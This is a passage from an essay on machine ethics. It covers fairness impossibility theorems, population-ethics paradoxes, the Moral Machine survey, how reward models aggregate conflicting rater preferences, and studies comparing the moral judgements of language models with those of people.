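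Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a rule can achieve both equal error rates and equal PPV if people adjust their behaviour to it. By Chouldechova's equation, such a rule must make the base rates equal unless the predictions are perfect. The proof shows that such rules exist, but not that a court could find one. Where the conflict remains, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that if a model is calibrated for the population as a whole, its violations of the three conditions, suitably weighted, add up to a total "unfairness budget". For a given budget, reducing one violation means increasing another.

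Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace this kind of conflict to research on school and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, rather than to work on machines. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a performance for members of some group. Robert Thorndike wanted the number of people a test selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. In 1971, Richard Darlington proved that these standards conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues found almost the same exceptions 45 years later. The research on tests largely stopped after 1976, without agreement on which standard to use.

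The later theorems were new results because they concern different criteria, but COMPAS mainly made an old conflict public. It also made the conflict easier to measure, because reporters could request thousands of scores and count the errors, which nobody can do with a judge's unstated hunches.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration might be necessary for a prediction to be fair. This is a simplified version of his example. Everyone in two rooms has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever that chance is above a half. In room A, ten people have 90 per cent coins and ten have 10 per cent coins. In room B, ten have 60 per cent coins and ten have 40 per cent coins. On average, each room will produce ten heads and ten tails. The program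 will have predicted heads for one of the ten tails in room A and four of the ten in room B. The false positive rate is therefore 10 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, even though the base rates are equal, and it's hard to see how the program has wronged anyone in room B.

The example is persuasive against the idea that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but what it implies about defendants is less clear. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she co-wrote, which argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A defendant's risk, unlike a coin's bias, may depend on how other people have treated him. Someone also chose which facts about him to collect, and may have chosen facts that are more informative about one group than another.

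If Hedden is right, the theorems show that some of the criteria people called fairness were only possible signs of it, not that fairness contradicts itself. That would correct our moral ideas in the way the repair view predicts. Philosophers might not have examined these criteria so closely if nobody had tried to program them.

### Ranking populations

Philosophers had already found conflicts in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit described several in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Gustaf Arrhenius later turned such paradoxes into impossibility theorems. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) restates one that needs only four principles. A comparison of four populations shows how it works, where 100 stands for a wonderful life and 1 for a life barely worth living.

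| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a million others at 1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people, all at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people, all at 3 |

1. B is at least as good as A, because it doesn't make things worse to add lives worth living while also making everyone else better off.
2. C is at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and a great many people gain at the expense of a few. (Anyone who thinks a million is too few can choose a larger number.)
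3. D is better than C, because it has the same number of people and they are all better off.
4. A is at least as good as D, because a population of people with wonderful lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The first three steps together imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the fourth, so at least one step must be rejected. Some philosophers reject the fourth and accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than any population of very happy people. Others reject a different step, and there is no consensus on which one is wrong.

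Eckersley argues that this matters for any machine that pursues a single objective. Such an objective scores every outcome, or at least ranks them all. A ranking can't be circular, so the objective must break at least one of the four principles. Letting the machine learn its objective from people doesn't avoid the problem, because if their judgements are circular, any complete ranking it learns will contradict some of them.

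Eckersley's examples include systems that allocate a hospital's money or its doctors' time, and so trade some patients' length of life against other patients' quality of life or fertility. He is not worried about driverless cars, which will almost never be able to foresee a dilemma and choose a victim. It's unclear how much harm the theorem predicts even in hospitals. A hospital's program might have an objective that ranks D above A and never face a choice remotely like that. Eckersley replies that small decisions already involve the same tensions, which is plausible, but he doesn't describe a system that has gone wrong because of them.

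Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain, in one of two ways. The first is to give the machine a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two of the comparisons in such a circle unranked. If it left out only the comparison between A and D, the other three steps would still imply that D is better, so the pair would be ranked after all. The second is to have the machine assign probabilities to different rankings. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. For a circle of *n* steps, that 25 per cent becomes 1/*n*.

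The drawback is that the machine may be unable to choose an action. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing can be the worst choice in a hospital, and the person it asks may hold all four principles too. Ross's theory leaves a similar gap in guidance.

A machine that treats unranked options as interchangeable can also end up with a worse option than it started with. Suppose it does not rank A against D, or B against C. Starting from D, it could switch to A, then to B, and then to C. No single switch would be to an option it ranked lower, yet everyone is worse off in C than in D. The machine could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it had given up and refusing anything worse than any of them, but then what it may do would depend on its past choices.

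Parfit and Arrhenius found these conflicts without thinking about machines. A person can hold all four principles all their life because nobody asks them to rank every possible population, but a machine with a single objective has to violate at least one. Building the machine therefore forces a choice that philosophers already knew was needed. Thinking about machines also led to a modest advance. Arrhenius had considered leaving some comparisons between populations open, and Eckersley showed that fewer of them need to be open than Arrhenius had proposed.

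### Putting moral questions to a vote

Moral principles can conflict between people as well as within one person, and a machine that serves many people needs some way of dealing with their disagreements. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) measured such disagreement using about 40 million decisions, collected in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car about to crash, and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one set of characters or swerve and kill another. The researchers randomly varied the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or animals, and whether they were crossing the road illegally, to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

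On average, people strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. According to MIT News, differences linked to culture and geography were larger than those linked to respondents' age, education, income or politics. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries:

- The western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The eastern cluster contains many Asian countries, including Japan. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
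- The southern cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries, along with France and some places with French influence. Its preference for sparing humans over animals was much weaker, and its preference for sparing women was stronger.

People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The respondents were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, so they don't represent their countries. They also had to choose a victim. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when people could instead say that a car should treat the characters equally, most did, so some of the apparent preferences may come from how the question was asked. Anthropologists already knew that cultures differ in how they treat old people, but the experiment made the disagreement public and put numbers on it. Real cars will hardly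 ever face these dilemmas, so the experiment didn't force anyone to make such a choice in practice.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used the data to build a system that decides new dilemmas by estimating how each of about 1.3 million respondents would vote and then combining the votes. *Do androids dream of being good people?* (2023) objects that learning from such data reduces ethics to imitating the majority. Designers say that a machine must not be biased against women or black people, whatever the majority thinks, so they already accept that the majority can be wrong. They would presumably also want to keep sadists out of the survey, which requires a moral standard before they collect any answers.

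This seems a sound objection to treating votes as moral evidence. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already declared in 2017 that cars must not select victims by age or other personal features, and it would be strange to think that votes on a website had refuted it. The objection has less force against a vote meant only to win public acceptance, like the one Susan Anderson suggested, and Awad and colleagues speak of "socially acceptable" principles. The objection also doesn't show that machines can only imitate majorities. We recognise that a majority is prejudiced by appealing to other things people believe, such as that sex is irrelevant to the value of a life, and a machine could learn those beliefs too. The article allows that robots may learn to do the right thing. Its deeper claim is that ethical life also involves aspiring to be a good person, which no survey could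 test.

### Training one model on people who disagree

Companies now have to combine people's preferences whenever they train a language model on human ratings. Raters usually compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The scores form a single ranking even when the raters disagree.

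Suppose someone asks whether to tell their dying father that his business has failed. The possible answers are to tell him now, to tell him only if he asks, and to lie if he asks. Three of five raters prefer them in that order. The other two rank telling him only if he asks first, lying second, and telling him now last. If every rater compares every pair, "only if he asks" wins seven comparisons, "tell him now" wins six, and "lie" wins two. A reward model trained on these comparisons will therefore score "only if he asks" highest, although three of the five raters would rather tell him now. Without the lie as an option, "tell him now" would have won by three votes to two.

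Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that reward models trained on conflicting preferences in effect use this method, called the Borda count. It may well have picked the better answer here, since no rater considers that answer the worst. But the result changed because of an option that no rater thought best. The developers also might never notice that they had chosen a voting rule.

Every voting rule has some such defect. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that nobody can compare how strongly different people feel. Having that information would help, but a rater who only picks the better of two answers doesn't supply it.

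In 2025, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared the average satisfaction people get from a trained model with the highest average any model could have given them. In the worst cases, the standard training methods do extremely badly. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has a much better guarantee. It trains a model whose answers would, on average, do at least as well as any rival's in a vote. In the example, its answer would be to tell the father now.

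Majority preferences can form a cycle, so that no answer wins. If a third of raters prefer X to Y to Z, a third prefer Y to Z to X, and a third prefer Z to X to Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Kaizhao Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that no reward model can represent majority preferences that contain a cycle, and that under their assumptions about raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. These results concern what can happen, and other work from the same year found that under plausible conditions the standard method does follow the majority.

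In a cycle like this, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. That is a fair way to share out something people merely want, but an odd way to give moral advice, because two people in the same position could be told opposite things for no reason.

Voters have known about these paradoxes for centuries, but nobody needed to combine everyone's opinions about what to tell a dying father, because families decided for themselves. Training a model that advises millions of families forces the choice, because the company has to settle on some way for the model to answer. The company could train it to describe the main views and leave the decision to the user, but somebody would still have to decide which views to include.

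## How do language models and people compare in moral judgement?

The builders of Jeremy and MedEthEx had to choose an ethical theory before their programs could answer anything. A language model can answer moral questions without anyone making that choice. If someone asks one whether to report a colleague who falsifies expenses, it will usually list some considerations and recommend something. Researchers therefore ask how good the answers are and what the model bases them on, but they less often give people the same tests. The limit view is a claim about how machines differ from people, so nobody can assess it by testing only machines.

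### Delphi

Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues put Delphi online in October 2021. They built it by training an existing language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, mostly made by American crowdworkers. Delphi learned to take some account of circumstances. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. In the team's own tests, people agreed with up to 92.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose model without this training.

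Users soon found Delphi verdicts as bad as the one on genocide that Colin Allen mentioned. The more lasting criticism, from Zeerak Talat and colleagues, was that Delphi's method took a record of what some people think and presented it as a verdict on what is right. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, make a similar point using arithmetic. Nobody would call a system good at mathematics for perfectly predicting how people answer mathematical questions, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller.

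The comparison is fair, but mathematicians can prove that a popular answer is wrong, while ethicists have no way of doing so that everyone accepts. This is one reason a large sample of ordinary judgements seemed a sensible place to start.

Kilov and colleagues also cite 2022 experiments by Josh Albrecht and others, in which language models got "superhuman" scores on a set of ethical questions but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The experimenters could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything morally important.

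In the journal version of the Delphi paper, published in January 2025, Jiang and colleagues make a smaller claim, describing Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants. They acknowledge that it has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They trace their approach to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethicists look for the principles behind the considered judgements of competent people. Rawls meant judgements made calmly and with the facts in view, which is not how crowdworkers usually label sentences. Jiang and colleagues also favour a hybrid in which stated principles correct what the model has learned, much as Allen and Wallach had recommended.

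### Moral Turing tests

Allen, Varner and Zinser also saw that a machine could fail their moral Turing test by being noticeably better than people. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether the machine or the human is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on OpenAI's GPT-4, using written explanations instead of actions. Five of their ten transgressions were moral, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight philosophy students explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers kept the best answer for each. GPT-4 answered the same question under a length limit, and the researchers kept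 its first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students' answers, and agreed more with GPT-4. Their ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest. On a scale from −10 to +10, the median score for agreement was two points in GPT-4's favour. For example, a participant who sided with GPT-4 in five pairs, with the student in three and with neither in two would have that score.

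The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right. Most said they had recognized the chatbot's answers by their word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were so good that they stood out from the students'.

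However, most of these cases have obvious answers, such as that armed robbery is wrong, so the experiment mainly compared how well GPT-4 and the students explained those answers.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a harder comparison, in which GPT-4o wrote advice on fifty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column where the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. About 900 Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Readers write to the column about hard questions, so this is better evidence that a model can handle a real dilemma. It also makes Sparrow's story about Adam and his phone app less far-fetched than it was in 2021.

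Both studies measured what ordinary people think of the answers. Their ratings help predict whether they will take a model's advice, but are weaker evidence that the advice is right, because people can prefer an answer for its tone or tidiness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in fluent language when the evidence doesn't support it, much as people see faces in clouds. Aharoni's participants even rated the writer of GPT-4's answers as a better person, although no person had written them.

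### When nobody points out what matters

Test cases usually make the morally relevant details easy to spot. Kilov and colleagues point out that the cases leave out irrelevant detail, use loaded words such as "steal" and end with a clear choice. In one published case, Emma reviews gadgets for a large audience, and a company sends her a product that she finds "potentially harmful to users". That wording makes it easy to notice that harm to users matters.

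Kilov and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on the same six models. The first used twelve published cases like Emma's. The models and 22 lay people listed up to five morally relevant features of a case, gave each a weight and a reason, recommended an action, and named any further information that would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

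The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories with neutral wording and many irrelevant details. In one, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a family that has offered to take in a cat. It is warm and has recently rained. The parents and their three young children are thin and wear worn-out clothes, and boxes and bags cover the floor. The children try to hug Ethan. A train goes by. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what else Ethan should do, if anything. Most readers will probably start to worry about the children without being told that anyone is neglecting them.

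This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. The table shows the estimated chance that a rater would prefer the model's list of features to the lay person's, converted from the log-odds that Kilov and colleagues report.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
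| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at recognising what further information it needed.

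Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal". The direction does change for two of the models, but even the worst model would win about two comparisons in five. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. GPT-4o's result needs particular caution, because the researchers had used GPT-4o itself to remove the loaded language and add the irrelevant detail.

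It is also unclear how well the raters could judge the answers. About eight raters compared each pair, and on average 73 per cent of them agreed with the majority. Random choices would have produced about 64 per cent. The second experiment also included answers by professional moral philosophers, and the raters did not significantly prefer these to the lay answers on any task. This may be because philosophers have no special skill with everyday problems. It may also be because lay raters can't recognise such skill, which would make their ratings of the models less informative too.

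The second experiment is more relevant to the limit view than the Turing tests are, because it tests the moral perception that Guarini's experiment left out. Three of the six models did worse than ordinary people, but the other three matched them, which is hard to explain if machines are incapable of moral perception. The models in both this experiment and the Turing tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

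### Looking for competence

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that researchers should test not only a model's moral performance but also its moral competence, which depends on why it gives its answers. This matters in practice because a model that has only learned which answers sound right may fail in a case unlike those it learned from. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author and philosopher Joshua May, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant.

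One of the three obstacles to measuring competence that Haas and colleagues name is the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Models have been trained on most of the tests written by psychologists and philosophers, and on commentary about the answers, so researchers need cases outside the training data, preferably ones that invite a wrong answer. According to UAB Reporter, one of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. That could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son, who would then be raising his own genetic half-brother. A model that relied on resemblance might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have had sex. A competent model would instead identify any other reasons to worry about the arrangement.

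The second obstacle, "moral multidimensionality", is that many considerations can bear on a decision, and which ones do depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people would allow it to keep a birthday party secret. The day of the week makes no difference. Researchers should therefore vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details to see which ones change a model's answer, much as they might check whether an autonomous weapon responds to wounded people or only to a red cross.

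Many current models would do badly at ignoring irrelevant details. UAB Reporter quotes the paper's example of models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

The third obstacle is pluralism. Moral standards differ across cultures and areas of life, so a model with users around the world can't be graded against one set of answers. May and his co-authors doubt that a clever test can solve this problem, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

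May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. His position is some way from the limit view because he treats competence as something to test for. A defender of the limit view could reply that a model which passed every test would only be a better imitation, and it is hard to see what evidence could answer that. If a model's verdicts on new cases changed with the relevant facts and stayed the same when only irrelevant ones changed, the remaining objection would have to be about something like consciousness, which such tests were not meant to detect.

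Few existing tests check whether a language model can identify the information it needs to make a moral judgement. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, 33 asked for a justification, and only 3 tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. In their assessment, only one required a model to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information.

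In that paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put software agents into text-based adventure games and recorded their immoral actions. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that using a language model's moral knowledge to steer the agents reduced their immoral behaviour by 39 per cent without making them worse at the games. This is encouraging because Snoswell and colleagues think models understand morality much better than they act on it, and nearly all the other tests consist only of questions.

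Some newer tests, such as *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), evaluate how a model reasons through a dilemma and not only what it concludes. MINT Lab says that experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and that models on average met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning. This fits the worry that models have learned to sound inoffensive, but it is hard to say whether 41.5 per cent is low without knowing how people would score.

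*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions rather than against a human baseline. An advantage is that nobody has to decide first which moral answers are correct. However, people might not meet the conditions either, which could weaken any argument that uses the result against machines.

### Giving people the same tests

Most people would consider a model less competent if its verdicts on two cases depended on which it read first. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether order affects the verdicts of professional philosophers. More than 300 philosophers took part, along with other academics and people outside universities. Some participants first judged pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway train, and then judged diverting a train towards one person. Others judged the two cases in the opposite order. People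 who consider the push first are more likely to treat the two acts as equally bad.

The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which many of them had presumably taught.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about different versions of the scenario before answering, but this did not reduce the order effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion on it, did no better. Whether a choice was framed in terms of lives saved or lives lost also swayed the philosophers. These were difficult cases, on which people feel pulled both ways, and order presumably would not change a philosopher's judgement of a clear wrong such as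 armed robbery. The same allowance should apply to models, since researchers often test them on dilemmas.

People may not even notice that they have changed sides on a moral question. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden to rate how far they agreed with moral statements in a survey on a clipboard. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page over, glue on the back of the clipboard removed two of the statements and exposed others that said the opposite. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

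The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Some may have been too polite to object, or may have doubted their memory. Even so, the result makes people's stated reasons look like a less reliable guide to why they hold a view.

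Language models do something similar. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study by Keenan Samway and colleagues, who gave more than 50 models 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models relied more on duties when they reasoned before answering, and more on consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. They may have made up their justifications, as Hall's participants did.

People also fail to act on their moral judgements, the same fault that Snoswell and colleagues find in models. In a 2014 survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60 per cent of ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy who had.

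### Where models and people differ

Some studies have compared people and models directly, and in one of them people were clearly more consistent. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers to a questionnaire about abstract moral values predicted judgements about concrete cases. MINT Lab reports that for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the abstract answers accounted for between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in the concrete judgements, compared with between 17 and 38 per cent for people. Even for people, the values they professed left most of the variation unexplained.

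Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several models with samples of people, using dilemmas from earlier research and everyday ones from Reddit. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When following a moral rule would lead to worse consequences, the models' bias towards doing nothing, known as omission bias, was stronger than people's.

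Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and a model answers no. It might also answer no if she asked whether she should keep quiet about it. The people in the study did not have this bias. The bias is a more basic failure than an order effect, because both questions offer the nurse the same choice.

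The researchers also compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from this training. If so, the biases are a problem for people who take advice from these models, but they don't support the limit view, because developers could train the models differently.

Models also disagree with one another. In a 2025 study by Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen, seven models judged more than 10,000 personal conflicts that people had described on Reddit. MINT Lab says that Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story in 79 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared that person in 87 per cent. But taken together, the models' verdicts came close to the consensus among people. So whether a machine judges as well as people do may depend on the model.

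### The parity argument

In the film *I, Robot*, a detective asks a robot whether a robot can write a symphony, and it replies, "Can you?" We can answer much of the evidence against machines in the same way, by asking whether people do any better. The steps of this parity argument are as follows.

1. Many people fail some requirement, such as giving the same verdict whatever order the cases come in.
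2. Those people are nonetheless capable of moral judgement.
3. So meeting the requirement is not necessary for moral judgement.
4. So a machine's failure to meet it doesn't show that the machine is incapable of moral judgement.

This is valid, and it refutes some quick arguments. Keshet complained that a model may defend promise-keeping in one conversation and promise-breaking in the next, but Hall's participants did something close to that within one survey.

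The argument does not show that machines are capable of moral judgement. A calculator would not meet the requirement either, because it could not take the test. The argument also does not cover differences of degree. If competence requires a reasonable amount of consistency, people might have enough and a model too little, as Nunes's figures and the bias towards "no" suggest. This gives little support to the limit view, though, because the difference may shrink with the next model.

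A better reply is that people have the capacity even when they fail to use it. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the language, and would see the mistake if it were pointed out. Similarly, a philosopher whose verdict depends on the order of the cases knows that the order is irrelevant, and would be embarrassed to learn that it had made a difference. On this view, people who fail the requirement have made a mistake in using an ability that models lack.

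That might be true, but it needs evidence, and the evidence about people is mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a chance to reflect, but the order of the cases still affected their answers. More of them might have corrected themselves if they had seen how people tend to answer when the cases come in the other order.

We should allow models whatever help we allow people, including a chance to reconcile incompatible answers. Prompting can also bring out ability that isn't apparent in a model's first answer. MINT Lab describes an experiment in which asking models to consider what would have happened in different circumstances raised their accuracy on moral questions by 9 to 16 per cent. If a person's improvement after a hint is evidence that they already had the ability, it is hard to deny that the same is true of a model.

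A person who learns that she judged a friend too harshly may apologise and be more careful for years, while a model without a memory may make the same mistake in its next conversation. We also know people from much more than their answers to surveys. We have seen them notice that a neighbour was lonely, or own up to something when they could have kept quiet, so one inconsistent answer does little to change our opinion of them. A model's answers are most of the evidence we have about it, so it is reasonable to give inconsistency more weight.

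Defenders of the limit view can also choose a requirement that people meet, such as being conscious or having a life of one's own. Nobody doubts that people meet these requirements, including the psychopaths and brain-damaged patients in the studies described earlier, so the parity argument doesn't work against them. But defenders who rely on such a requirement have to explain why moral judgement needs it, and they can't do that by pointing to models' bad answers.

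## When does a failed implementation count against an ethical theory?

Defenders of the repair view also need to be careful about what they infer from a machine's bad answers. If a program that applies an ethical theory gives a terrible answer, or none, the theory may be at fault, but the programmer may also have made a mistake, the machine may have too little information about the world, or perhaps nobody should have tried to apply the theory directly.

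The philosopher Daniel Dennett said in a 2006 talk that AI "makes philosophy honest". People often fill in a missing step in an argument from common sense without noticing, whereas a program will stop or do something absurd. Dennett also complained, in an essay in *Daedalus*, about philosophers who were so sure they could dismiss AI on "general principles" that they hadn't bothered to look at it. Confident predictions of this kind have a poor record. Descartes thought a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it, which language models now do routinely.

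Wallach's 2010 argument is different, and concerns how people reach moral judgements more than which judgements are right. Philosophers and psychologists tend to study one ingredient at a time, such as reasoning, emotion or quick intuition. Anyone building a moral machine has to decide how the ingredients work together, and Wallach thought no existing model of human moral judgement was comprehensive enough to help. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) list what a machine that deals with people may need besides reasoning, including emotions, empathy, sociability, some idea of what other people are thinking, a grasp of what symbols mean, a body in contact with its surroundings, and consciousness.

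They try to fit some of these parts together in LIDA, Stan Franklin's computer model of the mind, which uses global workspace theory. Small processes called codelets each search the current situation for one kind of thing, and thousands of them could be looking for morally relevant features. Codelets that find related things form coalitions, which compete for attention. The winning coalition's information goes out to the whole system, which then selects a response. Franklin thinks this cycle happens five to ten times a second, and that a deliberate decision takes several cycles.

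A model like LIDA raises questions that are easy to overlook in a book about moral psychology. For example, how worried must a nurse be about a lonely patient before she interrupts her medicine round? LIDA doesn't specify this, but someone who used it to build a robot nurse would have to. We don't know enough about how people work to answer the question, and learning more about that wouldn't tell us when the nurse *ought* to stop.

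### Can we learn ethics this way?

In 1994, the computer scientist James Gips hoped that implementing ethical systems would reveal the knowledge and assumptions built into ethical theories. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject this and the other reasons machine ethicists give for their work. They argue that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason morally. Emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant features of a situation influence people's judgements, so a machine that emulated human morality would have to combine these factors rather than rely on ethical theory alone.

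This is a fair point about how people judge, but Gips was talking about theories of how they should judge. A program could expose a hidden assumption in Kant's ethics even if nobody has ever reasoned as Kant recommended. The objection is even weaker against Wallach, who agrees that many factors shape moral judgement and thinks building a machine makes this easier to see.

Some machine ethicists give a different reason for building moral machines, which is that they expect machines to become better moral reasoners than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection to this seems more damaging. They reply that we would need a standard of moral truth to recognise better reasoning, and that if a machine discovered a new moral truth, we would have to accept it on faith. Likewise, when a program gives a surprising verdict, we may be unable to tell a discovery from a bug. However, some of the best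 results so far didn't require settling any moral question. Anyone could see that Gauthier's definition sent a program into an endless loop, or that Singh's first version of Kant's test contained a contradiction.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies that don't all defend the same reasons for building such agents. The Andersons say that their work forces people to examine inconsistencies and to think about real dilemmas instead of the extreme ones in ethics courses. They also say it offers a fresh perspective, because people asking how machines should treat them are no longer asking how to improve their own position. They compare this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing what their place in society will be. The comparison is too generous, because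 people choosing rules for a care robot still know whether they are rich or poor and whether they are likely to need care, even if knowing that they won't be the robot removes one source of bias.

Another contributor, the roboticist Alan Winfield, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand". In 2014, Winfield and his colleagues built a small robot that could predict when another robot, standing in for a person, was about to fall into a hole, and move to intercept it. When two of these "people" approached the hole at once, the robot kept switching between them, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. Winfield says one lesson is that it is a fallacy to think a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people can. That is a lot to conclude from one simple design, since the programmers could have made the robot stick to its first choice.

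He and Dieter Vanderelst later found that they could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. So nearly all of the program predicted what would happen, and very little of it dealt with ethics. Engineers could spend years on such a machine and learn far more about prediction than about ethics.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, think that attempts to build moral agents will help answer whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm. They also cite the principle that MedEthEx learned. They concede that philosophers might have made similar progress without building anything, but reasonably reply that it doesn't follow that philosophers would have done so.

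However, they also argue that machines could learn ethics without anyone defining it in computational terms, just as machines learned to play Go. If so, we might get a good moral adviser without getting a better theory of ethics. Go players can at least learn from the machines' strange moves, because they can see that those moves win games.

### Redefining morality to fit the machine

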